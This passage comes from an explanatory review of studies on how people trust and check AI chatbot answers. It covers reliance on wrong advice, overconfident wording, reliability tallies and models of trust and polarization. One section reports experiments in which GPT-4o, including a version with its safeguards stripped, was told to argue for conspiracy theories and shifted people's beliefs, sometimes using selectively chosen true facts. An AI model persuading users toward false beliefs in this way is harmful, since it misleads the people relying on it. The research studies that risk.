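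In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants, and followed right advice slightly more often. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, it is unclear how much each contributed. Learning from feedback over many questions also differs from responding to a single answer. Payment without feedback had a smaller effect in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments.

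But people with money and feedback also did much better without the chatbot, getting 64% right compared with 42% for the others. Wrong advice brought them down to 45.5%, a loss of about 19 points, while the others fell to 31%, a loss of about 12. Each person faced only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the difference between these losses may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that wrong advice lowered accuracy less among people with money and feedback, who rejected more of it but also had more right answers to lose.

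### When following the advice is reasonable

Deferring to a source that is usually right is a good policy, as Shaw and Nave say. A rough estimate from their results is that access to the chatbot would improve people's accuracy as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time, assuming they kept following its advice at the same rates. That threshold is low because people working alone did badly on these puzzles. It would be higher for experts answering questions in their own field.

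Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions that their model got wrong, so participants could not benefit from its answers. They also tried the questions on three stronger models released in 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on what was apparently the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but often answered the others correctly. People using one of those models might well have done better than people with no AI. The experiments therefore measure how much people defer to an AI when it is wrong, and the harm in ordinary use also depends on how often the AI is wrong.

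Chatbots should often be compared with search engines, too. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked elsewhere, so neither set of experiments shows how people would have done with an ordinary search. Chatbots may be the safer choice for false stories spread by foreign governments. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots in NPR's test passed on such stories uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and they are the AI answers people most often see without asking for them.

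Some of the three effects are easier to justify as reasonable trust than others. A person who knows nothing about a film loses little by adopting the answer of a source that is right half the time, as long as a mistake does no harm. Giving up "I don't know" is harder to justify when a mistake would do more harm, as it would with a question about a medicine rather than a turtle. Confidence has to meet a stricter standard, calibration, which means it should match how often the source is right. A confidence of 76% would have been about right for a model that answered three in four such questions correctly. The people who reported it were treating a very unreliable source as fairly reliable, and the experiment gave them no way to find that out.

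### Wording and style

Since people can't see how likely an answer is to be right, they may judge it by how it sounds. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited English speakers who were also fluent in French, German or Japanese, 45 for each language. The participants saw hard geography questions and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves.

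When an answer opened with words expressing near certainty, people relied on it 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They relied less on hedged answers. But they relied even more on plain statements, such as "The answer is", which express no level of confidence, than on strongly worded ones. Most chatbot answers are plain statements, so training a model to stop using words like "definitely" would achieve little, and might make things worse, unless the model also learned to hedge when it was likely to be wrong.

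Rathi and colleagues also tested models on multiple-choice questions, telling them to express confidence or doubt in each answer. Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English and 15% in Japanese. Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate gives the chance that a strongly worded answer is wrong and a person relies on it, which is about 7.5% in English and 12% in Japanese. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, the chances were 25% and 55%. The error and reliance rates come from different sets of questions, and all the models are now old, so these numbers are useful mainly for comparing languages.

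A hedge that works in one language may do little in another. The models hedged much more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do, but this may not make Japanese users safer. Bilingual people who took "I think" as a warning in English were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, where such phrases are a normal part of polite speech.

An AI system's style can also make up for wrong answers. Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated an eloquent AI system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers (Radboud University, *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*). Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that a more conversational chatbot weakened people's usual suspicion that machines lack human intuition, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026,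 *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Both studies concern how people judge the chatbot, not whether they believe what it says.

### Changing minds about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test than the color of a cartoon turtle, because most people have already heard something on both sides. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose ratings were between 25 and 75 out of 100. Each person then exchanged up to ten messages with GPT-4o, which the researchers randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory.

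In the first of three experiments, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. When it argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by an average of 13.7 points, and when it argued against, belief fell by 12.1. One participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior. The results were similar in the second experiment, which used the ordinary version, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. OpenAI's safeguards had done almost nothing to stop the model from arguing for conspiracy theories when told to.

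For someone who starts at 50%, a rise of 13.7 points equals the effect of one report from a source with a reliability of about 0.64. By that measure, a whole conversation with a persuasive chatbot had less effect than one sentence from the witness at the bridge. People deferred to the model much more on the film questions, probably because they had no other information to weigh against its answer. The conspiracy experiments had no control group that talked with the chatbot about an unrelated subject, so some of each change may come from people being asked twice or giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The difference of about 26 points between the two randomly assigned groups is better supported than either change alone.

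Compared with people who heard the model argue against the theory, those who heard it argue for the theory also rated its arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and trusted AI slightly more afterward. Costello and colleagues think this may be because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that argued for the theory was agreeing with them.

In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. The average rise in belief dropped to 4.8 points, while the average fall was 11.2, about the same as before. In roughly 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory, it failed to, often because it began by arguing for the theory and shifted to arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Belief fell by about 14 points in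 those conversations, which lowered the average for the whole group. In the remaining 85%, the average rise works out at roughly 8 points. The instruction therefore reduced the average rise partly by making the model change sides, and it had a smaller effect when the model kept promoting the theory.

In this experiment, a second AI system checked the model's individual claims and rated their accuracy almost equally, at 90 out of 100 when the model argued for the theory and 91 when it argued against it. So the model could still mislead people with mostly true statements, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A fact-checker going line by line might find little to correct. Reducing confident falsehoods therefore wouldn't remove the other ways a chatbot can make someone's beliefs less accurate.

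The same experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot can make beliefs more accurate. Arguing against the theories lowered belief by 11 to 13 points in all three experiments, including the one in which the model had to be truthful, so the effect doesn't depend on false claims. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories and skepticism about vaccines and climate change. Few users will meet a chatbot instructed to promote a conspiracy theory. What users hear will depend mostly on how developers train the model, and a truthful model seems to be more persuasive.

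### What a correction does

Costello and colleagues later told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory that the AI might have misled them, and then had them talk with a second AI that identified the false claims and rebutted each one. This lowered belief by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with its level just after the persuasive conversation. In both experiments, people ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

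This is encouraging because it shows that a false belief acquired from a chatbot need not be hard to correct. But the correction was close to ideal, since it came within minutes, addressed the specific claims the person had heard, and plainly warned that the earlier conversation was misleading. People who had just read that warning may also have reported less belief than they felt. The researchers did not measure belief again weeks later, so the experiments do not show how long the false belief would have lasted without the correction, or how long the correction's effect lasted.

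Outside a laboratory, a correction first has to reach the person who needs it. A newspaper that prints a wrong figure can publish a correction where its readers may see it. But if a chatbot gives someone last year's asylum support rate in July and the company fixes the answer in August, that person ordinarily won't hear about the fix. Someone who feels 76% sure of the answer also has little reason to ask again.

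## Tracking reliability when the truth comes to light

Outcome-based tracking means revising the estimate of a source's reliability after every check. For example, someone who discovers that a chatbot gave last year's asylum support rate as the current one can correct the figure. The mistake is also evidence that the chatbot is less reliable, so they can trust its next answer about benefits somewhat less.

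### Keeping a tally

Statisticians call the standard rule for this beta-binomial updating. It counts each checked answer as a hit or a miss. The user starts with an imaginary record, a prior count of hits and misses that represents their expectations before any checking, and adds the real results to it. The estimated reliability is the share of hits in the combined record. With a prior hits, b prior misses, h observed hits and m observed misses,

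estimated reliability = (a + h) / (a + b + h + m)

Suppose a user starts with four imaginary hits and one miss, for an estimate of 0.8. The user checks ten answers and finds seven right, so the estimate falls to 11/15, or 0.73. A more stubborn user who starts with 40 hits and 10 misses also begins at 0.8, but the same ten results lower the estimate only to 0.78. The size of the starting count therefore determines how much evidence it takes to change someone's mind, though it matters less as checks accumulate. If 700 of 1,000 checked answers were right, both estimates would be within half a percentage point of 0.70.

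The estimate serves as r in Bayes' rule when the next answer arrives. It is still uncertain after only ten checks. The first user's estimate of 0.73 has a standard deviation of about 0.11, so the true reliability could easily be 0.65 or 0.80.

When a user expects a source to be right, a wrong answer changes their estimate of its reliability more than a right answer does. If the estimate starts at four right answers and one wrong one, or 0.80, another right answer raises it to 0.83, while another wrong answer lowers it to 0.67. A sharp loss of trust after an early error can therefore be reasonable.

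### Why rare errors are hard to find

If a chatbot is wrong 1% of the time, the chance that n checked answers are all correct is 0.99^n. That chance first falls below 5% at n = 299, so a user has to check about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

| Error rate | Checks needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Time needed at one check a week |
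|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 3 months |
| 10% | 29 | 7 months |
| 5% | 59 | 14 months |
| 1% | 299 | nearly 6 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 58 years |

A user also can't tell how often a source is wrong from seeing one error. In 300 checks, a source that is wrong 1% of the time will make three errors on average. A source that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 15% chance of making three or fewer, so a user could easily confuse the two, although the second misleads twice as many people. Few people will check 300 answers themselves, but a public record could pool the checks of many people.

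As AI systems improve, their remaining errors become harder for any one user to find. This matters mainly when errors are concentrated in particular topics. If errors are spread evenly, a user who checks 50 answers from a source with a 1% error rate will probably see no errors and estimate its reliability at about 98%, which is close to the truth. Now suppose a chatbot is wrong on one in five questions about local elections and right about everything else, and local elections make up a twentieth of what the user asks. Its overall error rate is still 1%, but only two or three of the 50 checked answers would be about local elections, and there is a better than even chance that all of them would be right.

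### What people learn when they see every outcome

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people close to ideal conditions for tracking an AI's reliability. In each of 50 rounds, a participant watched a one-second animation of colored dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which color had the most dots, along with a confidence score. The participant judged whether the AI was right, immediately found out, and earned a cent for each correct judgment. The colors had equal numbers of dots, so people could succeed only by learning how the confidence scores related to the AI's accuracy, not by watching closely.

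The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four versions of the AI, each of which was right half the time. The typical scores in the table are calculated from the distributions the researchers used.

| AI's confidence scores | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | People's accuracy, rounds 1–10 | People's accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
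| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

In the first ten rounds, people accepted 62% of the wrong answers from the AI with overconfident scores, but in the last ten they accepted only 19%.

To describe how people learned, Li and Steyvers fitted a model with two changing quantities:

log odds that the AI is right = b + w × log odds of its stated confidence

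Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and log odds are their logarithm. The number b is baseline trust, and w is the weight a person gives to the confidence score. After each round, both numbers change in proportion to how surprising the result was, scaled by a learning rate.

With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. So people revised their trust most after results that exposed the miscalibration, which were confident mistakes in one group and right answers given with low confidence in the other. The rates for w, the weight people gave to the AI's confidence scores, showed the opposite pattern. With the overconfident AI, the rate was 0.55 after right answers and 0.05 after wrong ones. By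 the end, on the fitted averages, people treated a stated confidence of 50% as about a 13% chance of being right. The model predicted about three quarters of individual judgments, so these rates are less certain than the accuracy figures.

Reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people failed to learn, meaning they were right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 rounds. Fewer than 15% failed in the other groups. Those who failed mostly ended up ignoring the scores, while those who succeeded learned to read a high score as a warning. Forum AI's results suggest that polish can be a warning sign in chatbot answers about news, and readers might find that just as hard to learn.

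The success with overconfident scores depended on the scores still being lower when the AI was wrong. Ordinary chatbot answers lack this feature. If every answer comes in the same assured tone, there are no differences in confidence to which w can be applied, and a user can learn only the overall share of right answers, as with the tally.

### Updating by half, or not at all

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) compares people's estimates of an AI's reliability with the beta-binomial rule. Each of 240 people got ten questions about grammar, ten about travel plans and ten about pictures, for 7,200 trials in all. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to a simulated AI. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. After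 each question, people saw the AI's answer and the correct one, then rated the chance that the AI would get the next question right.

To apply the rule, the researchers needed each person's prior count, so before each task they asked people what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. For example, someone at 60% who would move up to 64% or down to 54% is reasoning as if they had already seen nine answers. The researchers therefore compared each person with their own stated expectations, not with an outside standard of how open-minded people should be.

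On average, people's ratings moved in the right direction but only about half as far as the rule required. The main estimate was 0.52 of the required change, and other ways of handling inconsistent replies gave 0.47 to 0.49. When the rule required a drop of six points, ratings typically fell by about three.

That average combines two patterns, since people mostly either left their estimate alone or changed it by about the right amount. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), an August reanalysis of the data by the same researchers, reports that 67.3% of the changes in people's ratings were exactly zero. When ratings did move, they moved by about 0.95 of the step that the rule required. Selecting only the ratings that moved makes people look more responsive than they are, and the researchers warn against reading the 0.95 as proof that people learn by Bayes' rule.

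Some of the zeros may be due to rounding. A person at 90% with a prior count of 20 should move up by only half a point after a right answer, and may not bother to touch the slider. But some people never moved it in 30 trials, although the results they saw were as surprising, on average, as everyone else's. Their final ratings had an average error of about 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for people who moved the slider at least once. They may have learned without reporting it. If they didn't learn, more evidence would not have helped them, whereas someone who adjusts by half as much as they should will eventually get close to the truth.

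Li and Steyvers' participants seem to have learned well and those of Biswas and colleagues poorly, though both groups got full feedback. The difference in tasks probably explains part of this. Li and Steyvers asked people to judge right or wrong, which they could do correctly with only a rough idea of what the scores meant. Biswas and colleagues asked for a percentage and gave people ten trials per task to work it out. Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments also fit the hopeful view that people can learn from feedback, since money and feedback together led people to reject wrong advice more often.

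None of these experiments closely resembles ordinary use, because the researchers always revealed the truth immediately. Li and Steyvers note that learning would probably be harder if people found out the truth late or never. Their participants typically finished the experiment, which included 50 checked answers, in about nine minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot ten factual questions a week and checks one of the answers would take almost a year to check 50.

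### How often people check

People say they check AI output quite often. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or not at all. When participants in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) chose from a list of things they always verify, 68% chose factual content and about half chose numbers. The gap between 13% and 68% suggests that the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask.

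Replies were more ambivalent in another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). People reported a moderate amount of double-checking, but on average they neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise. About 39% said high stakes prompted them to check.

Records of behavior give a lower figure. In *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), Anthropic used AI classifiers to study 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January, and reports that users checked facts in 8.7% of them. Many of these conversations probably involved little factual content, and the company could not see checks that people made elsewhere or in their heads. It also left out very short exchanges, which probably include many quick factual questions. Fact-checking was 3.7 percentage points less common in conversations where Claude produced something such as a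 document or an app.

The easiest way to check the AI summaries above search results is to open the sources they cite, but people seldom do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. Many searches are too trivial to need a second look, so these figures don't measure carelessness.

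*Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. These users may still open very few links, because someone who clicks once a month could truthfully say yes.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded what people did when checking was easy. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong about half the time. People could click a button to search Google or use any other site or chatbot, and a browser extension they had agreed to install logged the pages they visited.

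Most people either always checked other sources or never did. 82 people visited at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, while 63 never visited one. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. Links the chatbot supplied made up only about 1% of the non-AI pages visited. People probably check more than usual when they know researchers are recording them and have a search button in front of them, so the 63 who never checked are more informative than the 82 who always did. Those 63 would learn almost nothing about a chatbot's reliability from other sources, and could judge its answers only by how plausible they seemed.

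A check also has to reveal the truth. In this experiment, visiting more ordinary web pages did not predict more accurate answers, though visiting other AI tools did. The researchers had picked the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily seem to confirm them. The correct answer can also change after the check. The researchers' answer to a question about forest area per person was Suriname, but an update to their source after the experiment changed it to Guyana.

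Inaccurate checks distort a user's tally of a chatbot's right and wrong answers, and more checks of the same kind don't fix it. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time, and a quick search gives the correct verdict on its answers 90% of the time. If the search's mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, the user's estimate of the chatbot's accuracy will settle at about 86%. If the search tends to repeat the chatbot's mistakes, the estimate will be higher, and it may exceed the chatbot's true accuracy.

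### Which answers people check

The tally gives a fair estimate only if the checked answers are typical of the rest. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of those who answered the question about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This is a sensible way to catch errors with little effort, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

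A chatbot might give a user 100 answers, of which 10 are wrong. Four of the wrong answers and six of the right ones look odd, so the user checks only those ten and finds four errors. Counting only the checked answers, the user would put the chatbot's reliability at 60%. Counting every unchecked answer as right, the user would put it at 96%. The true figure is 90%. The user missed the other six errors because those answers looked fine.

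Yazan and colleagues found no sign that people were more likely to check an answer when the chatbot was wrong. This means people couldn't tell which answers needed attention, which is bad for catching errors, but it makes a tally of the checked answers more useful for estimating reliability because they are then a fair sample. The people who checked all six answers were in a good position to learn how often that chatbot was right on such questions, as long as their checks were sound.

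Some people stop checking once they trust the system, as several of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they had. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and its users start with four imaginary hits and one miss, about a third of them will find no errors in their first five checks, which raises their estimate to 0.9. If they stop there, they will keep overestimating the chatbot, while users who saw an early error keep checking and end up nearer to 0.8. The average estimate across all users will then be too high, even though each user followed the rule correctly for as long as they checked. Someone who gives up on chatbots after a bad start can make the opposite error and keep underestimating them, because they never see that later answers would have been better.

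### When the source changes

A tally is also reliable only if the source stays the same. A user who checks one answer a week will have checked 26 by the time a model is six months old. The error rate would have to be at least about 11% for the user to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error in those checks. If the company then replaces the model, much of that small record is out of date.

Yazan and colleagues ran into this problem while designing their experiment. They had planned to use questions that two AI models had both answered badly, taken from a public collection, but found that current models could answer most of them. Someone who had carefully learned to distrust chatbots on those questions would now be too suspicious. Newer models are usually better, so old records will often understate how reliable current models are.

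The usual remedy is to give old results less weight. Suppose 45 of 50 checked answers from a model's old version were right, and 7 of 10 from the new version are right. Pooling all 60 answers gives an estimated reliability of 0.87. If the user gives the old answers a tenth of their original weight, so that they count as 4.5 right and 0.5 wrong, the estimate is 0.77. Which estimate is better depends on how much the model has changed, and users usually know little about that.

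Changes to an AI system are harder to allow for when the product's name stays the same. A company can send some questions to a small, cheap model and others to a larger one, so two answers in the same chat window can come from different models. It can also change the hidden instructions or how long the model reasons before answering. Turning web search on or off changes which facts the system is likely to get wrong. A user who sees only the product's name will count all these results in one tally, so their estimate of its reliability will be an average across different setups and may not apply to the next answer.

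### Uneven skill across topics

People's impressions of a chatbot carry over from one task to another. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, each extra 10 points of belief in the AI at the end of one task predicted about 3 extra points at the start of the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Someone who finished the picture questions with 90% belief in the AI instead of 60% would start the grammar questions about 9 points higher, even though the AI was right only 30% of the time on those. After accounting for the person's belief, the AI's actual accuracy on the earlier task added nothing to the prediction, so a mistaken impression would carry over as much as a correct one.

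The researchers treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as irrational, which seems too strict. A user who doesn't know how a system's skills are related has some reason to expect a system that plans travel well to do well at grammar too, much as an employer expects a careful bookkeeper to write careful letters. Whether a carry-over of 3 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely skills are correlated in real systems, which the experiment could not show because the researchers set the accuracy for each task in advance.

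Those skills can be very uneven. AI systems fail at some tasks that people find easy and succeed at others that people find hard, a pattern researchers call a "jagged frontier". Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to this pattern in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Some people saw failures on the simplest diagrams, and others saw them on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

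More failures led to lower bids, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. This 6-cent drop was small compared with the change in the tool's apparent value. A chance at 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average at a 90% success rate and 25 cents at 50%, a fall of 20 cents. By the beta-binomial rule, a response that weak would fit a prior count of about 23 answers. This comparison is rough, because success also depended on the instructions participants wrote, and some people may dislike gambling.

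Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had expected easy failures to lower bids more, since nobody would ask a person who can't draw three boxes in a row to draw seven with a fork in the middle. People may have realized that human standards of difficulty don't apply to an AI tool, which would help them track its reliability. Or they may have counted the failures without noticing whether the diagrams were easy or hard. An exploratory analysis found that people who rarely read or watch anything about AI did bid less when all five failures were on easy diagrams.

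Keeping a separate tally for each topic avoids misjudging a chatbot on one topic by its record on another, but it requires many checks. If the chatbot has a 1% error rate on each of ten topics, a user would need about 300 checks per topic, or 3,000 in total, to have a 95% chance of seeing an error in any given topic. Separate tallies also don't help the first time someone asks about a new topic. A voter who has never asked a chatbot about a county commissioner race has no such record, and may trust it because it has been good with recipes and emails.

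## Judging a source when the truth stays unknown

A voter who asks a chatbot about a county commissioner race may never have checked its answers on such races, but can still ask whether the answer sounds right and whether other sources agree with it. People apply both tests to each other. Most would believe a stranger who said the bank was closed for a holiday, but would want a second opinion if the stranger said it had burned down. Neither test requires knowing the truth, so people can use both even when they can't check a source's past claims against outcomes. But an unreliable source can pass the first test if its answer fits a false belief the hearer already holds, and the second if other sources make the same mistake.

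### Trust based on plausibility

*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) describes and tests the philosopher Erik Olsson's model of plausibility-based tracking. After each report, a hearer in the model updates both how strongly they believe the claim and how much they trust the source. An unlikely report from a trusted source leads the hearer to believe the claim somewhat more and trust the source somewhat less.

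Write p for the credence and x for a possible reliability of the source. The hearer doesn't know the true reliability, so the model gives each possible value a weight, τ(x). The average of x under these weights is the expected trust, T. If the source says that the claim is true, then

new p = (T × p) / (T × p + (1 − T) × (1 − p))

new τ(x) = τ(x) × (x × p + (1 − x) × (1 − p)) / (T × p + (1 − T) × (1 − p))

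The first formula is Bayes' rule with T in place of r. The second multiplies the weight on each possible reliability by the chance that a source of that reliability would have made this statement, given what the hearer currently believes. When p is below one half, weight shifts toward low reliabilities and trust falls. Trust rises when p is above one half and doesn't change when p is exactly one half.

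Suppose a chatbot keeps saying that a candidate has dropped out of a race. One hearer starts with a credence of 0.20 that this is true, and another with 0.30. Each hearer's initial trust in the chatbot follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, with an expected value of 0.67, as if the chatbot had already been right twice and wrong once.

| Times heard | First hearer's credence | First hearer's trust | Second hearer's credence | Second hearer's trust |
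|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

If the chatbot keeps repeating itself, an initial difference of 0.10 between the two hearers is enough to leave them far apart. The first hearer's trust drops below one half after the sixth report, when the credence has reached 0.48. From then on the hearer treats the chatbot as more often wrong than right, so each repetition lowers the credence. The second hearer's credence passes 0.5 on the second report. After that the chatbot seems to be saying something true, so trust rises and the credence climbs toward certainty.

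Both hearers moved too far because the model counts each repetition as new evidence. A chatbot that repeats a stored answer has not made a new observation, unlike a witness who walks to the bridge each morning and reports that it is open. The first hearer's credence should therefore stay near 0.33 and the second's near 0.46. Asking again can still expose an error if the chatbot's answer changes, but hearing the same answer again is no reason to become more confident.

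The formulas are also inexact when the reports really are separate. A report links the claim's truth to the source's reliability, because the source is more likely to be reliable if the claim is true, but the model drops this link before the next report. For the first hearer, exact Bayesian arithmetic gives odds of (n + 1) to 4 after n separate reports, so the credence would be 0.43 after two reports and 0.50 after three, and would keep rising. Partly for this reason, von Sydow and colleagues call the model's hearers "naive" Bayesians, though they think the formulas may still be a reasonable rule of thumb.

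### What simulations show about it

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, tested the rule of thumb on simulated people. According to von Sydow and colleagues, each person received ten reports about one claim and began with an expected trust of about two thirds. Some revised their trust using Olsson's formula, while others kept it fixed. The researchers ran each setting 1,000 times and measured how far the final credences were from the truth.

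The two groups did about equally well, though those who revised their trust did slightly worse when the source was much better than chance. Neither group did well with a source that was usually wrong, although Olsson's formula allows for one. This is because, under the second formula, someone who starts with no opinion, at 0.5, learns nothing about the source from its first report, but the report still changes their credence. They then judge the next report against a belief that came from the same source, so a consistently wrong source looks just like a consistently right one.

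Prior knowledge helps break this circle. In further simulations, people started with a degree of belief in each claim equal to the true share of such claims that are correct. Those who revised their trust in the source then did somewhat better than those who didn't, and their estimates of its reliability also improved, although large errors remained in many settings. A nurse can therefore learn something about a chatbot from how sensible its medical answers sound. Voters who ask a chatbot about minor races because they have read nothing about them can learn much less this way. Hahn and colleagues also identify conditions "where no strategy will help."

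Von Sydow and colleagues then simulated a network of 50 people discussing a true claim. In each of 50 rounds, everyone had a 10% chance of receiving some evidence, and people who were at least 80% sure sometimes told their neighbors what they thought. When the evidence had a reliability of 0.66, groups that revised their trust moved toward the truth fastest at first. Groups with fixed trust later overtook them, because some of the groups that revised their trust had permanently split into two camps. Once someone's trust in the other camp falls below one half, they treat every statement from that camp as evidence against what it asserts. The formula alone caused the split, since the simulated people had no desire to be right and no dislike of the other side.

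When the evidence had a reliability of 0.90, such splits did not last, and the groups that revised their trust also reached the truth sooner. So tracking a source's reliability by the plausibility of its claims harms a group most when the evidence is weak.

### Distrusting people who disagree

People in Olsson's model exchange opinions, but *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that groups can still split when their members exchange honest data instead. Its motivating example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which two groups of doctors who both want to help patients have come to distrust each other's studies.

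In their model, scientists choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that is in fact better. Those who think the new treatment is probably better test it and share their results with everyone. Those who prefer the old one produce no new information, since everybody knows how well it works. The scientists start with different credences and give less weight to data from colleagues whose credences are far from their own. If d is the gap between two scientists' credences, m is the strength of distrust, and e is the probability that the listener gave the data beforehand, then

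probability that the data are genuine = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − e)

Suppose a scientist has a credence of 0.50 and thinks a certain result has an even chance of occurring. Learning for certain that it occurred would raise the credence to 0.60, and learning that it didn't would lower it to 0.40. Now suppose m is 2 and the result is reported by a colleague whose credence differs by 0.3. The scientist thinks the report has a 70% chance of being genuine, so the scientist's credence rises only to 0.54. If the two credences differ by 0.5 or more, the report has no effect.

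Without such distrust, every simulated group reached a consensus, usually the correct one. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried in their model, 50% of the groups polarized, 40% agreed on the truth and 10% agreed on the false view. These shares depend on the settings chosen, as the researchers acknowledge, and a group counts as polarized even if only one member holds out. Other effects of distrust may matter as much as polarization. Distrust too weak to cause a permanent split still made groups take two or three times as long to agree, and stronger distrust left more people with the false belief.

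People's beliefs can grow further apart even as they all move toward the truth. In one of the researchers' examples, two scientists have credences of 0.6 and 0.3 in a new treatment. The first gets good results from it and raises their credence to 0.88, while the second discounts those results and rises only to 0.45. The gap has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so the second scientist will discount the next results more heavily.

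If people treated chatbots this way, accurate corrections would help the people furthest from the truth least. The evidence on this is mixed. In the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, people listened to a chatbot that disagreed with them, but they had all started out unsure about the theory. Someone certain of it might have dismissed the chatbot.

### Is there anything better?

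Someone who never learns whether a claim is true may have no better way to judge its source than by how plausible the claim seems. O'Connor and Weatherall argue that this is reasonable for an individual, even though it can harm the group. A parent whose pediatrician says that cow's milk contains no nutrition has good reason to doubt the pediatrician's other advice, and a scientist who gave full weight to data from known quacks would be irresponsible.

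Their simulations also understate the value of distrust. Everyone in them is honest and equally competent, so discounting a colleague's data can only do harm. They describe a 2015 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which one member of the group keeps producing skewed evidence for the worse option. The other members do much better if they can give less weight to evidence that looks unlikely to them, but some are still fooled because the skewed evidence has already shaped their idea of what is likely.

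People can also benefit from reaching a firm belief quickly. Von Sydow and colleagues give the example of a tiger in the forest. They add that they could not agree on how to interpret their results.

The defense is weaker than it first appears. In the simulations of single hearers, people who never revised their trust did about as well as those who revised it by plausibility, and without prior knowledge, revising mostly gave no advantage. Fixed trust does have to be set at a sensible level, which one person with one chatbot has no way to find, but a public test of many answers can supply it. Plausibility is therefore easier to defend as a reason to doubt a particular claim, such as an absurd answer, than as a way to grade the source. A long run of answers that sound right may show only that the chatbot and its user believe the same things.

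O'Connor and Weatherall suggest another rule, which is to be wary of sources whose evidence persistently differs from what most other sources report. The hearer then judges a source by whether it agrees with other sources rather than with the hearer's own beliefs.

### The jury theorem

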